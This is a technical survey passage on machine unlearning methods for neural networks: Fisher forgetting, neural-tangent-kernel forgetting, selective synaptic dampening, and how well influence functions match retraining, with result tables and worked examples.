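Correlated parameters may explain why a diagonal approximation distorts a Newton step more than it distorts noise. Suppose 100 words always occur together in a spam filter's emails, and the score of those emails should fall by 1. A step based on the diagonal sets each word's weight as if the other 99 weights were fixed, so every weight falls by 1 and the score falls by 100. Independent noise partly cancels, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight changes the score with a standard deviation of only 10. The noise is also less sensitive to errors in the curvature,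 because it scales with the curvature to the power of −1/4. If a diagonal entry is 100 times too small, the step is 100 times too long, but the noise is only about three times too large.

The version for deep networks therefore leaves the parameters where they are and adds only noise:

θ̂ + (λσ²)^(1/4) F_r^(−1/4) z

F_r is the diagonal Fisher information matrix on the retained set. In the house-price example, only the removed house has a swimming pool, so its entry for the pool coefficient is zero and only damping limits the noise added to that coefficient. The noise destroys the price stored there, which the Newton step could not do, without changing the prediction for any other house.

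Most of what a network learns from an image is mixed with what it learns from other images. The update no longer includes the gradient g, so the forget set affects it only by being left out of F_r. When the forget set is a small random sample, F_r and the noise are almost the same whichever images are in the set. The method then works only if the noise happens to be large enough to cover the distance between the original and retrained weights.

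Golatkar and colleagues kept this distance small by pretraining each network on other images and then fine-tuning it at a low learning rate. Runs with the same seed then start from the same trained weights and have less time to diverge. The loss on the retained data was convex and almost flat along the line between the original and the retrained weights, so noise in that direction would do little harm. The drawback is that the method can't remove any of the pretraining data.

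The exponent also changed in practice. The appendix reports that F_r^(−1/2), which gives even more of the noise to insensitive parameters, worked better than F_r^(−1/4). The general solution of the objective, ΣH_rΣ = λΣ_h, where Σ_h is the covariance of the remaining error, may explain why. If the error is larger in flat directions, with Σ_h proportional to H_r⁻¹, then the best Σ is also proportional to H_r⁻¹, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to H_r^(−1/2).

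### Results on a small convolutional network

The main tests used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Lacuna-10 (faces of ten celebrities). Golatkar and colleagues removed either 100 images of one class or the whole class. The retrained models made no errors on the retained set.

| Forget set | Forget-set error, retrained | Forget-set error, Fisher | Retained error, Fisher | Test error, retrained | Test error, Fisher | Information bound, thousand nats |
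|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 19.3% | 23.3% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 458.1 |
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 15.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 3.3 |
| Lacuna-10, one class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 13.2 |

With 100 CIFAR-10 images removed, error on the forget set was close to that of a retrained network. But the noise raised error on the retained data from 0 to 8.0% and left test error about five points higher than retraining did, so part of the apparent forgetting was general damage. On Lacuna-10, the noise removed too little information. The updated network misclassified 8.0% of the deleted faces but 14.5% of new faces, whereas the retrained network did worse on the deleted faces than on new ones.

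Fine-tuning on the retained set alone left the forget-set error at 0% in both 100-image tests. For whole classes, using gradient steps to raise the loss on the forget set looked better than Fisher forgetting. On CIFAR-10, it gave 100% error on the deleted class and 0% on the retained images. But Fisher forgetting did better on relearning time. To measure this, Golatkar and colleagues trained each updated network on all the data again and counted the passes until its loss on the forget set fell below a threshold. Networks from the simpler methods relearned quickly, while those with Fisher noise took longer, closer to the time for a network that had never seen the images. This is evidence that the noise removed information from the weights, although damage to the whole network could also slow relearning.

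### What a bound of thousands of nats means

The information bounds range from 3,300 to 458,100 nats. If the noise has the same covariance in both models, a divergence of K nats puts their centres √(2K) standard deviations apart. At 1 nat the distance is 1.4 standard deviations, and the two parameter distributions overlap heavily. At 3,300 nats it is 81, and at 458,100 it is 957. An attacker who knew both centres could tell the models apart with near certainty. Learning whether training included the forget set takes at most 0.69 nats, so a bound in the thousands offers no protection against it.

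Such a bound also assumes an attacker who can reproduce the training run, including the random seed. An attacker who doesn't know the seed faces much wider distributions, which may overlap, so the bound does not prove that an attack would succeed. The figure of under 1 nat for logistic regression came from distributions over 100 seeds, while each deep-network bound used a single seed, so comparing them overstates how much worse the method does on networks.

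The bounds are more useful for comparisons. At a fixed λ they rose with the size of the forget set, and raising λ lowered them but increased the error. However, computing a bound requires the retrained model, so it can help a researcher evaluate the method but is no use to a developer, who could deploy the retrained model instead.

### Linearising the network

*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) brought back a deterministic step. A network usually has more parameters than its training set has outputs to fit, so many parameter vectors fit the retained data equally well. The loss is flat along these solutions, so its Hessian doesn't determine which one retraining would reach.

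For example, a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. The retained example has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the deleted example has features (1, 1) and label 3. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), which fit both examples exactly, so g is zero and the Newton step changes nothing, even with damping. But gradient descent on the retained example alone leaves the second weight at zero, so retraining gives (1, 0). The correct change is therefore (0, −2), which does not affect the prediction on the retained example.

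Golatkar and colleagues extend this calculation to networks by treating the outputs as linear in the weights near the pretrained weights θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

Fine-tuning then becomes a linear regression in which each example's features are the gradients of its outputs. Gradient descent ends at the solution closest to θ₀, which can be calculated with and without the forget set using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of every pair of examples. The difference between the two solutions is the step, which moves the weights only in directions that leave the linearised predictions on the retained set unchanged. The method then adds noise with covariance λF_r⁻¹ to mask the errors of the linear approximation. The weights also tended to move less in the linearised model than in the real network, so the method lengthens the step with a geometric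 correction.

They tested this on networks fine-tuned on 500 images, of which they removed 25. Fisher forgetting needed so much noise to cover the distance to the retrained weights that it also erased much of what the network had learned from the retained images. The tangent-kernel version gave results close to retraining on errors, relearning time and an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set. They also bounded the information an attacker could gain by only submitting images and seeing the outputs. For one query, this bound was far lower than the bound for the weights, though queries with the deleted images revealed more than queries with other images.

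The method is limited to small datasets because the kernel has a row for every output of every retained example. It has about 5.6 million entries for 475 retained images and five classes, and would have 250 billion for 50,000 images and ten classes.

### Later tests

In January 2026, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, compared both methods with retraining. They fine-tuned an 18-layer network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes and then removed half the images of one class:

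| Model | Forget-set error | Retained error | Test error | Deleted images that an attack judged unseen | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 4.7% | – |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 27.0% | 3.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 12.7% | 7.3% | 11.2% | 47.3% | 3.0 |
| Tangent kernel | 7.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 4.7 |

Fisher forgetting again damaged the retained predictions. The attack also classified many more of the deleted images as unseen than it did for the retrained model, and such an excess can itself reveal that the images were deleted. The tangent-kernel version did better on almost every measure, though the attack still classified more of the deleted images as seen than it did after retraining. The retrained model is an imperfect reference because Hsu and colleagues pretrained the networks on the full CIFAR-10, from which the deleted images came,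 so even this model had probably been exposed to them.

Both methods failed when used to remove the whole class. After Fisher forgetting, the network misclassified only 14% of the deleted class, compared with 100% in the original tests on a different network. After the tangent-kernel version, the network misclassified 100% of the deleted class, but its accuracy on the four remaining classes fell to 25%, which is chance level.

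Hsu and colleagues also introduced a measure called residual knowledge. They make copies of a deleted image with slight random changes, then divide the share that the updated model classifies correctly by the share that a retrained model classifies correctly. If the updated model classifies 90 of 100 copies correctly and the retrained model 75, the ratio is 1.2. For the tangent-kernel version, the average ratio stayed above 1. They attribute this to the terms that linearisation ignores.

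An average slightly above 1 is weak evidence of remaining information, because two independently retrained models can produce it too. Suppose one model recognises 90% of the copies of a first image and 60% of a second, and the other does the reverse. The ratios of the first model's rates to the second's are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, although neither model was trained on either image. Hsu and colleagues give retraining a ratio of exactly 1, but that value is guaranteed only when a model is compared with itself. A low ratio is also ambiguous, because noise that damages all predictions lowers it too.

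Fisher forgetting is still a common baseline, though implementations differ. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) cites the original code's huge memory requirement as the reason for using a less demanding estimate of the matrix, taken from elastic weight consolidation. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak used a diagonal version to remove between 5% and 30% of the training data in a series of batches. On three image datasets, accuracy fell to between 10% and 33.5%, about the level of a model that always predicts the same class. Changing the noise level, the damping or the batch size did not prevent the drop.

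In the paper's experiments, removing just 25 images with Fisher forgetting reduced average accuracy to 84% on handwritten digits and 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% and 91% after retraining. These results may reflect the implementation more than the original method. The paper describes one version with a Newton step and another with noise alone, but doesn't state which was run. It also defines the matrix as the empirical Fisher, whose inverse makes both the step and the noise very large in a confident network.

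Fine-tuning repaired most of this damage. On the digits, one pass over the retained set raised accuracy from 84% to 98.7%. Fine-tuning on the retained set doesn't bring back the deleted information, because it is a function of the noisy weights and can't increase the divergence. Jasiorski and colleagues often got better results by adding replacement images that resembled the deleted ones, but this argument doesn't cover those images, because choosing them requires the forget set.

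## Selective synaptic dampening: the diagonal Fisher as an importance score

Fisher forgetting adds noise to every parameter and often damages predictions on the retained data. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) tried to avoid this by changing only a few parameters. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) selects parameters whose diagonal Fisher entry is much larger on the forget set than on the full training set, and shrinks them towards zero. The idea is that networks store details of particular examples in specialised parameters that matter little for other examples.

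### The selection and dampening rules

For parameter i, let aᵢ be the diagonal Fisher entry averaged over all training examples, and bᵢ the same average over the forget set. SSD selects the parameter if

bᵢ > α · aᵢ

and then multiplies it by

βᵢ = min(λ · aᵢ/bᵢ, 1)

The hyperparameter α sets how specialised a parameter must be before SSD changes it, and λ sets how much of it remains. The cap at 1 keeps a large λ from making parameters grow. Here is the rule applied to three invented parameters, with α = 10 and λ = 1:

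| Parameter | Old value | aᵢ | bᵢ | bᵢ/aᵢ | βᵢ | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| B | −1.20 | 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.083 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 4 | not selected | 0.50 |

C has the largest score on the forget set, but it is also important for the other examples, so SSD does not change it. With α = 50 and λ = 0.1, the values that Foster and colleagues used for photographs of faces, only A changes, to 0.0015.

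At α = 10 and λ = 1, dampening is still close to pruning, which sets every selected parameter to zero. Foster and colleagues wanted dampening to be more gradual than that, but each selected parameter is multiplied by a βᵢ below λ/α, which is 0.1 at these settings. A parameter with a ratio of 10.1 therefore loses 90% of its value, while one with a ratio of 9.9 is not selected and keeps all of it.

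The right α also depends on the size of the forget set. Since the forget set is part of the training data, aᵢ is at least k/n times bᵢ, so the ratio bᵢ/aᵢ can't exceed n/k. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the ratio can reach 100, and α = 10 selects the parameters that get more than a tenth of their total score from the forget set. If the forget set is 10% of the data, the ratio can't exceed 10, and α = 10 selects nothing.

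Comparing with the whole training set instead of the retained set saves time, because a developer can compute every aᵢ once, store the results and discard the data. Each later request then needs only the examples to be deleted.

### What the rule leaves out

SSD always moves the selected parameters towards zero. It does not take a Newton step or estimate the retrained parameters. The gradient g doesn't appear in its rule, so nothing in the rule indicates which way retraining would move a parameter.

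In the three-point example, the average Fisher entry is 2 over all the points and 4 on (2,8). With α = λ = 1, SSD halves the parameter from 3.17 to 1.58, which happens to be close to the retrained value of 1.5. If the third point is (2,2) instead, training gives 1.17 and retraining without that point gives 1.5. The Fisher entries in least squares don't depend on the labels, so SSD still halves the parameter, to 0.58.

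Shrinking a parameter also doesn't destroy the information in it. If the deleted house is the only one of 1,000 with a pool, SSD at λ = 1 multiplies the pool coefficient by 1/1,000, so the pool has almost no effect on predictions. But anyone who knows the factor can recover the coefficient and, with it, the deleted price. Foster and colleagues state that SSD has no mathematical guarantee.

### From protecting parameters to shrinking them

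The scores come from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for the opposite purpose, to protect the parameters that an old task needs. During training on a new task, they minimise

L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

where θ̂ holds the parameters after the old task, Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry on the old data, and c sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty follows from Bayes' rule if a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with precision Fᵢ for parameter i, describes what the old data say about the parameters.

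With this penalty, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks while staying accurate on the earlier ones. A penalty of equal strength on every parameter prevented it from learning the new tasks properly.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the scores by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise concentrated on parameters with low scores reduced game performance less than equal noise on all parameters, so the diagonal carries information about importance. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the concentrated noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters are unimportant. This matters more for SSD because it divides by aᵢ. If aᵢ is too small, the ratio is too large, and SSD may shrink a parameter that matters for the retained data.

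### When the score equals the second derivative

Foster and colleagues justify the score by stating that the diagonal Fisher "is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss", assuming that training has reached a minimum. The two are equal if the residual part of the Hessian has a zero diagonal, as it does in linear and logistic regression or when the model fits the data perfectly. They are also equal on average when the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities.

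A diagonal Fisher entry can differ from the second derivative of the loss even at a minimum. For example, suppose a model outputs θ² and has a single training example labelled −1, with half the squared error as the loss. The output can't be negative, so the best parameter is θ = 0. The Fisher entry there is 4θ² = 0, but the second derivative of the loss is 2.

SSD doesn't really need this equality, because the sensitivity of the outputs to a parameter is itself a reasonable definition of that parameter's importance. But the Fisher entry measures this sensitivity only for small changes, and SSD removes most of a parameter's value.

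The code also computes a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) say that in practice the scores are squared gradients of the loss, which require the true labels. Taking a ratio removes part of the resulting error, because if both averages are 99 times too small, the ratio is still right. But the ratio is too large when the model fits the forget set worse than the other data. Suppose a logistic regression gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the forget set, which is 1% of the data, and 0.99 elsewhere, with similar features throughout. The Fisher ratio is then about 8, while the empirical ratio is about 50, so at α = 10 only the empirical version selects the parameter. In the house-price model, the empirical ratio is too small. The model fits the deleted house exactly, so the house's empirical score is zero and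 SSD leaves the pool coefficient unchanged.

### Two weights that act together

Even exact diagonal entries can omit important information, because they score each parameter as if the others stayed fixed. For example, a linear model with weights (3, 1) outputs 4 for the retained examples if they all have features (1, 1), and 2 for the deleted examples if they all have features (1, −1).

Each weight has an average Fisher entry of 1 on both sets, so both ratios are 1 and SSD identifies neither weight as specialised. Yet lowering the first weight by 1 and raising the second by 1, to (2, 2), keeps the retained output at 4 and brings the deleted output to 0. The off-diagonal entries, +1 on the retained set and −1 on the forget set, would reveal this direction. Lowering α and λ until SSD selects both weights doesn't help, because SSD would then shrink them equally and reduce both outputs by the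 same proportion.

The outcome also depends on the choice of parameters. The same model can use the sum of the two weights, 4, and their difference, 2, as its parameters. Outputs on the retained examples then depend only on the sum, and outputs on the deleted examples depend only on the difference. If the forget set is 1% of the data, SSD at α = 10 and λ = 1 shrinks the difference from 2 to 0.02 and leaves the sum unchanged, which is almost exactly the right change. SSD therefore works well only if training places the deleted information in individual weights.

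### Tests on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18, with 11 million parameters, and on a vision transformer with 85 million. They removed whole classes, subclasses and random sets of 100 images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and CIFAR-20 groups them into 20 broader ones. The last two columns give the share of deleted images that an attack classified as training images, judging by how uncertain the model's predictions were. All figures are percentages:

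| Forget set | Retained accuracy, retrained | Retained accuracy, SSD | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, SSD | Judged as seen, retrained | Judged as seen, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 rockets, ResNet18 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 babies, ResNet18 | 73.1 | 44.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 lamps, transformer | 90.1 | 89.1 | 0 | 36.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
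| CIFAR-20 babies (part of "people"), ResNet18 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 8.9 | 44.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 random images, ResNet18 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 74.2 | 72.7 |

When removing rockets, SSD changed only 1.7% of the parameters and produced a model close to a retrained one on every measure. Before the removal, the attack classified 93% of the rockets as seen in training. Foster and colleagues report that SSD was on average closer to retraining than the other methods they tried, most of which train the network further.

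The other rows show two kinds of failure. Removing babies from CIFAR-100 lowered retained accuracy by 32 points, and doubling α to 20 recovered 29 of them while forget accuracy stayed at zero. When babies were only part of the class "people", the retrained network still recognised 80% of them as people because it had learned from pictures of other people. The dampened network recognised 9%, so it had lost knowledge that the retained images support.

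The result for random images is weak evidence of removal, because the original network, with nothing removed, was already about as close to retraining as the dampened network. Its forget accuracy was 95.3%, and the attack classified 75.8% of the deleted images as seen. In later tests with random forget sets, *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that SSD left forget accuracy between 99.5% and 100%, although the same networks were only 61% to 94% accurate on new images. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 baselines on single examples, using an artificial task that pairs colours with shapes, and found that only retraining succeeded for every example.

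Whole classes are an easier target. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *UnAct*, found that just blocking the deleted class's output came as close to retraining as any method they tested, and that none removed the class from the features that feed the network's last layer.

They also tried SSD with only a few images of the class to be removed. With five images from CIFAR-10, its results were 90 percentage points away from retraining, and choosing a new α for each number of images didn't close the gap. Sampling noise probably explains much of this. Suppose a parameter has a squared gradient of 100 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest, in every class. Its average is 1, but if one of the five images has the gradient of 100, bᵢ is 20 and SSD shrinks the parameter by 95%. This would happen to about 5% of such parameters, although none of them is specialised.

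SSD is faster than retraining. Removing the rockets from ResNet18 took 120 seconds with SSD and 1,805 with retraining. Each total includes about 111 seconds for loading and evaluating the model, so SSD's removal step took only around 9. Most of that went to computing the scores for the full training set, which later requests can reuse. On the transformer, SSD took 656 seconds and retraining 1,940, each including about 470 for loading and evaluation.

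### Scores without labels

The loss-free variant from 2024 replaces the Fisher entry with

Ωᵢ = average over examples of |∂‖f(x)‖²/∂θᵢ|

where f(x) is the vector of the model's outputs. The selection and dampening rules stay the same. This score needs no labels, which helps when, for example, a publisher supplies a catalogue of images that may have been in the training data. It comes from continual learning, where Benzing (2020) counts it among the three established measures of importance, along with the one used in elastic weight consolidation.

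Since the score uses absolute gradients instead of squares, the same α sets a different threshold. If a parameter's gradients are ten times as large on the forget set as on the training data, the squared scores differ by a factor of 100 and the absolute ones by 10. The score can also understate a parameter's effect on the prediction. If a model outputs 1 for each of two classes, a parameter that raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount determines which class is predicted, but its score is zero because the squared length of the output doesn't change to first order.

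In tests, the variant did about as well as SSD and sometimes better. It removed the lamps from the transformer completely, with a retained accuracy of 89.0%. For the rockets on ResNet18, Foster and colleagues varied α with λ fixed at 1:

| α | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

A wide range of values works, but a developer can't tell from the rule alone where it ends.

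### Seventy-five networks instead of one

SSD itself uses no random numbers, so Foster and colleagues ran it once per forget set, on one trained network. In October 2025, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues showed in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that the result depends heavily on the random seed used to train the network. They trained ResNet18 with 75 seeds for each dataset and ran each removal method ten times on every network.

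If σ_t² is the variance between trained networks and σ_u² the variance between removal runs on the same network, the average over I networks with J runs each has the variance

(σ_t² + σ_u²/J) / I

More runs on one network reduce only the second term. When the published SSD code was used to forget whole classes, the variance in retained accuracy averaged 120 between networks and 40 between runs on the same network. The mean of ten runs on a single network therefore has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the mean of one run on each of ten networks. Many of the differences between methods in the original SSD tests were smaller than 4 points. The drop to 44% for babies could be due to the class or to that particular network.

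The published code shows some variance between runs because it averages the gradients in each randomly composed batch before squaring them. Van de Ven explains that this shortcut is tempting because PyTorch's batch operations return only combined gradients. The shortcut can greatly change the ratio SSD uses. Suppose a parameter's gradient is +1 or −1 at random across the training data but always +1 on the forget set. The correct ratio is 1, but in mixed batches of 64 most of the gradient cancels and the average square is about 1/64. The computed ratio is then about 64, so SSD shrinks the parameter.

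Lanyon and colleagues corrected this by squaring each example's gradient separately. The table gives typical standard deviations between trained networks when removing whole classes, and the average number of networks needed to estimate each accuracy to within one point:

| Version | Spread of forget accuracy | Spread of retained accuracy | Networks needed, forget | Networks needed, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
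| SSD, published code | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2 | 494 |
| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 | 1,749 | 358 |
| Loss-free, published code | 0 | 3.3 | 1 | 43 |
| Loss-free, corrected | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

A few difficult classes greatly raise these averages, and many classes need far fewer networks. The corrected loss-free variant was very stable for whole classes but not for subclasses, where estimating its forget accuracy would take 168 networks.

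Correcting SSD's scores made its forget accuracy much less predictable, probably because of the threshold α. Lanyon and colleagues kept α at 10 and say that the corrected version still needs tuning. A CIFAR-20 class is 5% of the data, so with correct averages SSD selects a parameter only if more than half of its total score comes from that class. Some networks may have too few such parameters for SSD to remove the class.

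## What influence functions predict in neural networks

Unlike selective synaptic dampening, the influence function estimates what retraining would produce, so researchers can test it by retraining without an example and comparing the result with the prediction. The two agree closely in linear models when leverage is low, but they often disagree in neural networks. Whether the formula is useful for deletion depends on why they disagree.

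### Tests against retraining

After influence functions worked on logistic regression, Koh and Liang tried them on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training steps on a tenth of the MNIST digits, the network still hadn't converged, and not all eigenvalues of its Hessian were positive, so they added damping. For the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence on a test image, the predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

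This test was easier than handling a deletion request in two ways. Koh and Liang continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps without the image, rather than retraining from scratch. They also tested only the most influential images, whereas a deletion request can be for any image.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar tests on many networks, again continuing from the trained weights. They started with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because it can be learned by a network small enough for its exact Hessian to be inverted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also lower in deeper networks. The inverse was exact apart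 from damping, so poor matrix inversion can't explain these results.

For larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most predicted influence on it. The correlations with retraining were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
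| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Weight decay made a large difference for the two smallest networks, but VGG13 and ResNet18 did slightly better without it on CIFAR-10. LeNet's correlation on MNIST fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when the test image was one of median loss. In the small convolutional network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low predicted influence than for the most influential ones.

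On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15, but this is weak evidence about the formula's accuracy. To retrain, Basu and colleagues continued training for two passes over the data without the chosen photograph. When they did the same with all the photographs included, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.68, which can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

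Retraining from scratch has a similar problem, because the result varies with the random seed. Suppose removing an example changes a test loss by 0.001, while runs with different seeds typically differ by 0.01. Measuring the change to within half its size then requires averaging about 800 runs with the example and 800 without. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures used to validate influence estimates. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites it as one of several studies that found single-example retraining to be an unreliable reference. A low correlation may therefore reflect noise in the retraining as well as errors in the estimate.

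Hong and colleagues reduced this noise in their 2025 test by averaging over many seeds, and found that cruder curvature matrices gave worse rankings. That would be unlikely if influence estimates contained no information about retraining. The pessimistic view is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

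### Five parts of the gap

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between the result of retraining and the influence function's estimate into five parts. The paper defines a chain of training problems that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with the influence function formula. Each problem differs from the previous one in one way, so each part can be measured separately.

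The first change is to retrain from the trained weights rather than from the original random ones. With a strictly convex loss this makes no difference, because both runs reach the same minimum. A network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. In the earlier model with two weights, retraining from zero gives (1, 0), but retraining from the trained weights, (1, 2), leaves them unchanged because they already fit the retained example. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap.

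The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds λ times the identity to the curvature matrix. This has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, and the penalty keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.

The third part, the non-convergence gap, arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Continuing training without an example then changes the model both because the example is gone and because the model trains for longer. The influence function includes only the first effect.

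The last two parts are errors in the usual sense. The linearisation error comes from extending the tangent line to full removal, and the solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse matrix and g.

To measure the parts, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and solved every problem in the chain. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of successive solutions on the training data. Outputs have different scales in different tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

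| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
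| Autoencoder, digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In every network, the first three parts account for nearly all of the total. Even in the transformer, the linearisation and solver errors make up only about 5% of it. A better linear solver would therefore do little to bring the formula closer to retraining.

Much of the non-convergence gap does not count against a deletion update, because it reflects extra training. Bae and colleagues trained the networks in their comparison for 50% longer than the original network, but a developer who honours a deletion request would want a model retrained for the original length of time. The size of the warm-start gap is uncertain. Basu and colleagues found little difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights, so this gap probably depends on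 the network.

In further tests on a network trained on digits, stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, which agrees with the results of Basu and colleagues. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no clear effect. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. The small linearisation errors in the table therefore apply to single deletions, not to large batches.

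### The question the formula answers

If the first three parts are left out, what remains is a different training problem, whose solution the influence function approximates well. Bae and colleagues call that solution the proximal Bregman response function. For full removal, and with summed losses, it is the θ that minimises

Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) − L_f(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

where the sum runs over all n training examples, f is the model's output and L_f is the loss on the forget set. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the trained model, the second raises the loss on the forget set, and the third keeps the parameters close to θ̂.

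D is the Bregman divergence of the loss. For an old output u and a new output v, it is

D(v, u) = ℓ(v) − ℓ(u) − ℓ′(u)(v − u)

This is how far the loss at v lies above its tangent at u. For half the squared error it equals ½(v − u)², and for cross-entropy it is the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one. In both cases the labels cancel and the trained model's own predictions replace them, so θ̂ minimises the first term even if training stopped early.

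The link to the influence function takes one step. For a small change δ, the first term is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the loss on the forget set rises by approximately gᵀδ. Minimising

½δᵀGδ − gᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

gives δ = (G + λI)⁻¹g. The damped influence-function update with the Gauss-Newton matrix is thus the exact solution of this simplified problem, whether or not training converged.

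In the three-point model, retraining and the response function can give different answers. Suppose training stopped at θ = 3. Retraining to the minimum without (2,8) gives 1.5, but the response function without damping gives 1, because it uses the model's current prediction of 3 as the target for both retained points. The influence-function update gives 2.33, so the linearisation error is large, as expected for a point with a leverage of 2/3.

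In networks with thousands of examples, this error was small. Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with three references, using networks trained on digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
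| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated lists of numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so most of the values for retraining are indistinguishable from zero. The values in the last column are far outside that range. The rank correlations with the response function were somewhat lower, down to 0.52 for LeNet.

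In a further experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of the extra training. On four datasets, the influence function's correlation with this difference was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained weights. This suggests that the formula captures how an example affects further training.

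### Ranking examples or deleting them

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need the result of retraining. Someone looking for mislabelled training images, for example, only needs a list with the most likely candidates at the top, and both the response function and the influence function produced such a list in their tests. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) similarly uses the response function to explain which training texts affect a language model's outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped Gauss-Newton formula to set each example's weight when researchers steer a model through its internal activations.

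The response function may also suit data deletion. A developer who receives a deletion request wants to remove one person's data and otherwise keep the deployed model as it is. Retraining from scratch may change many unrelated predictions, while the response function penalises such changes directly.

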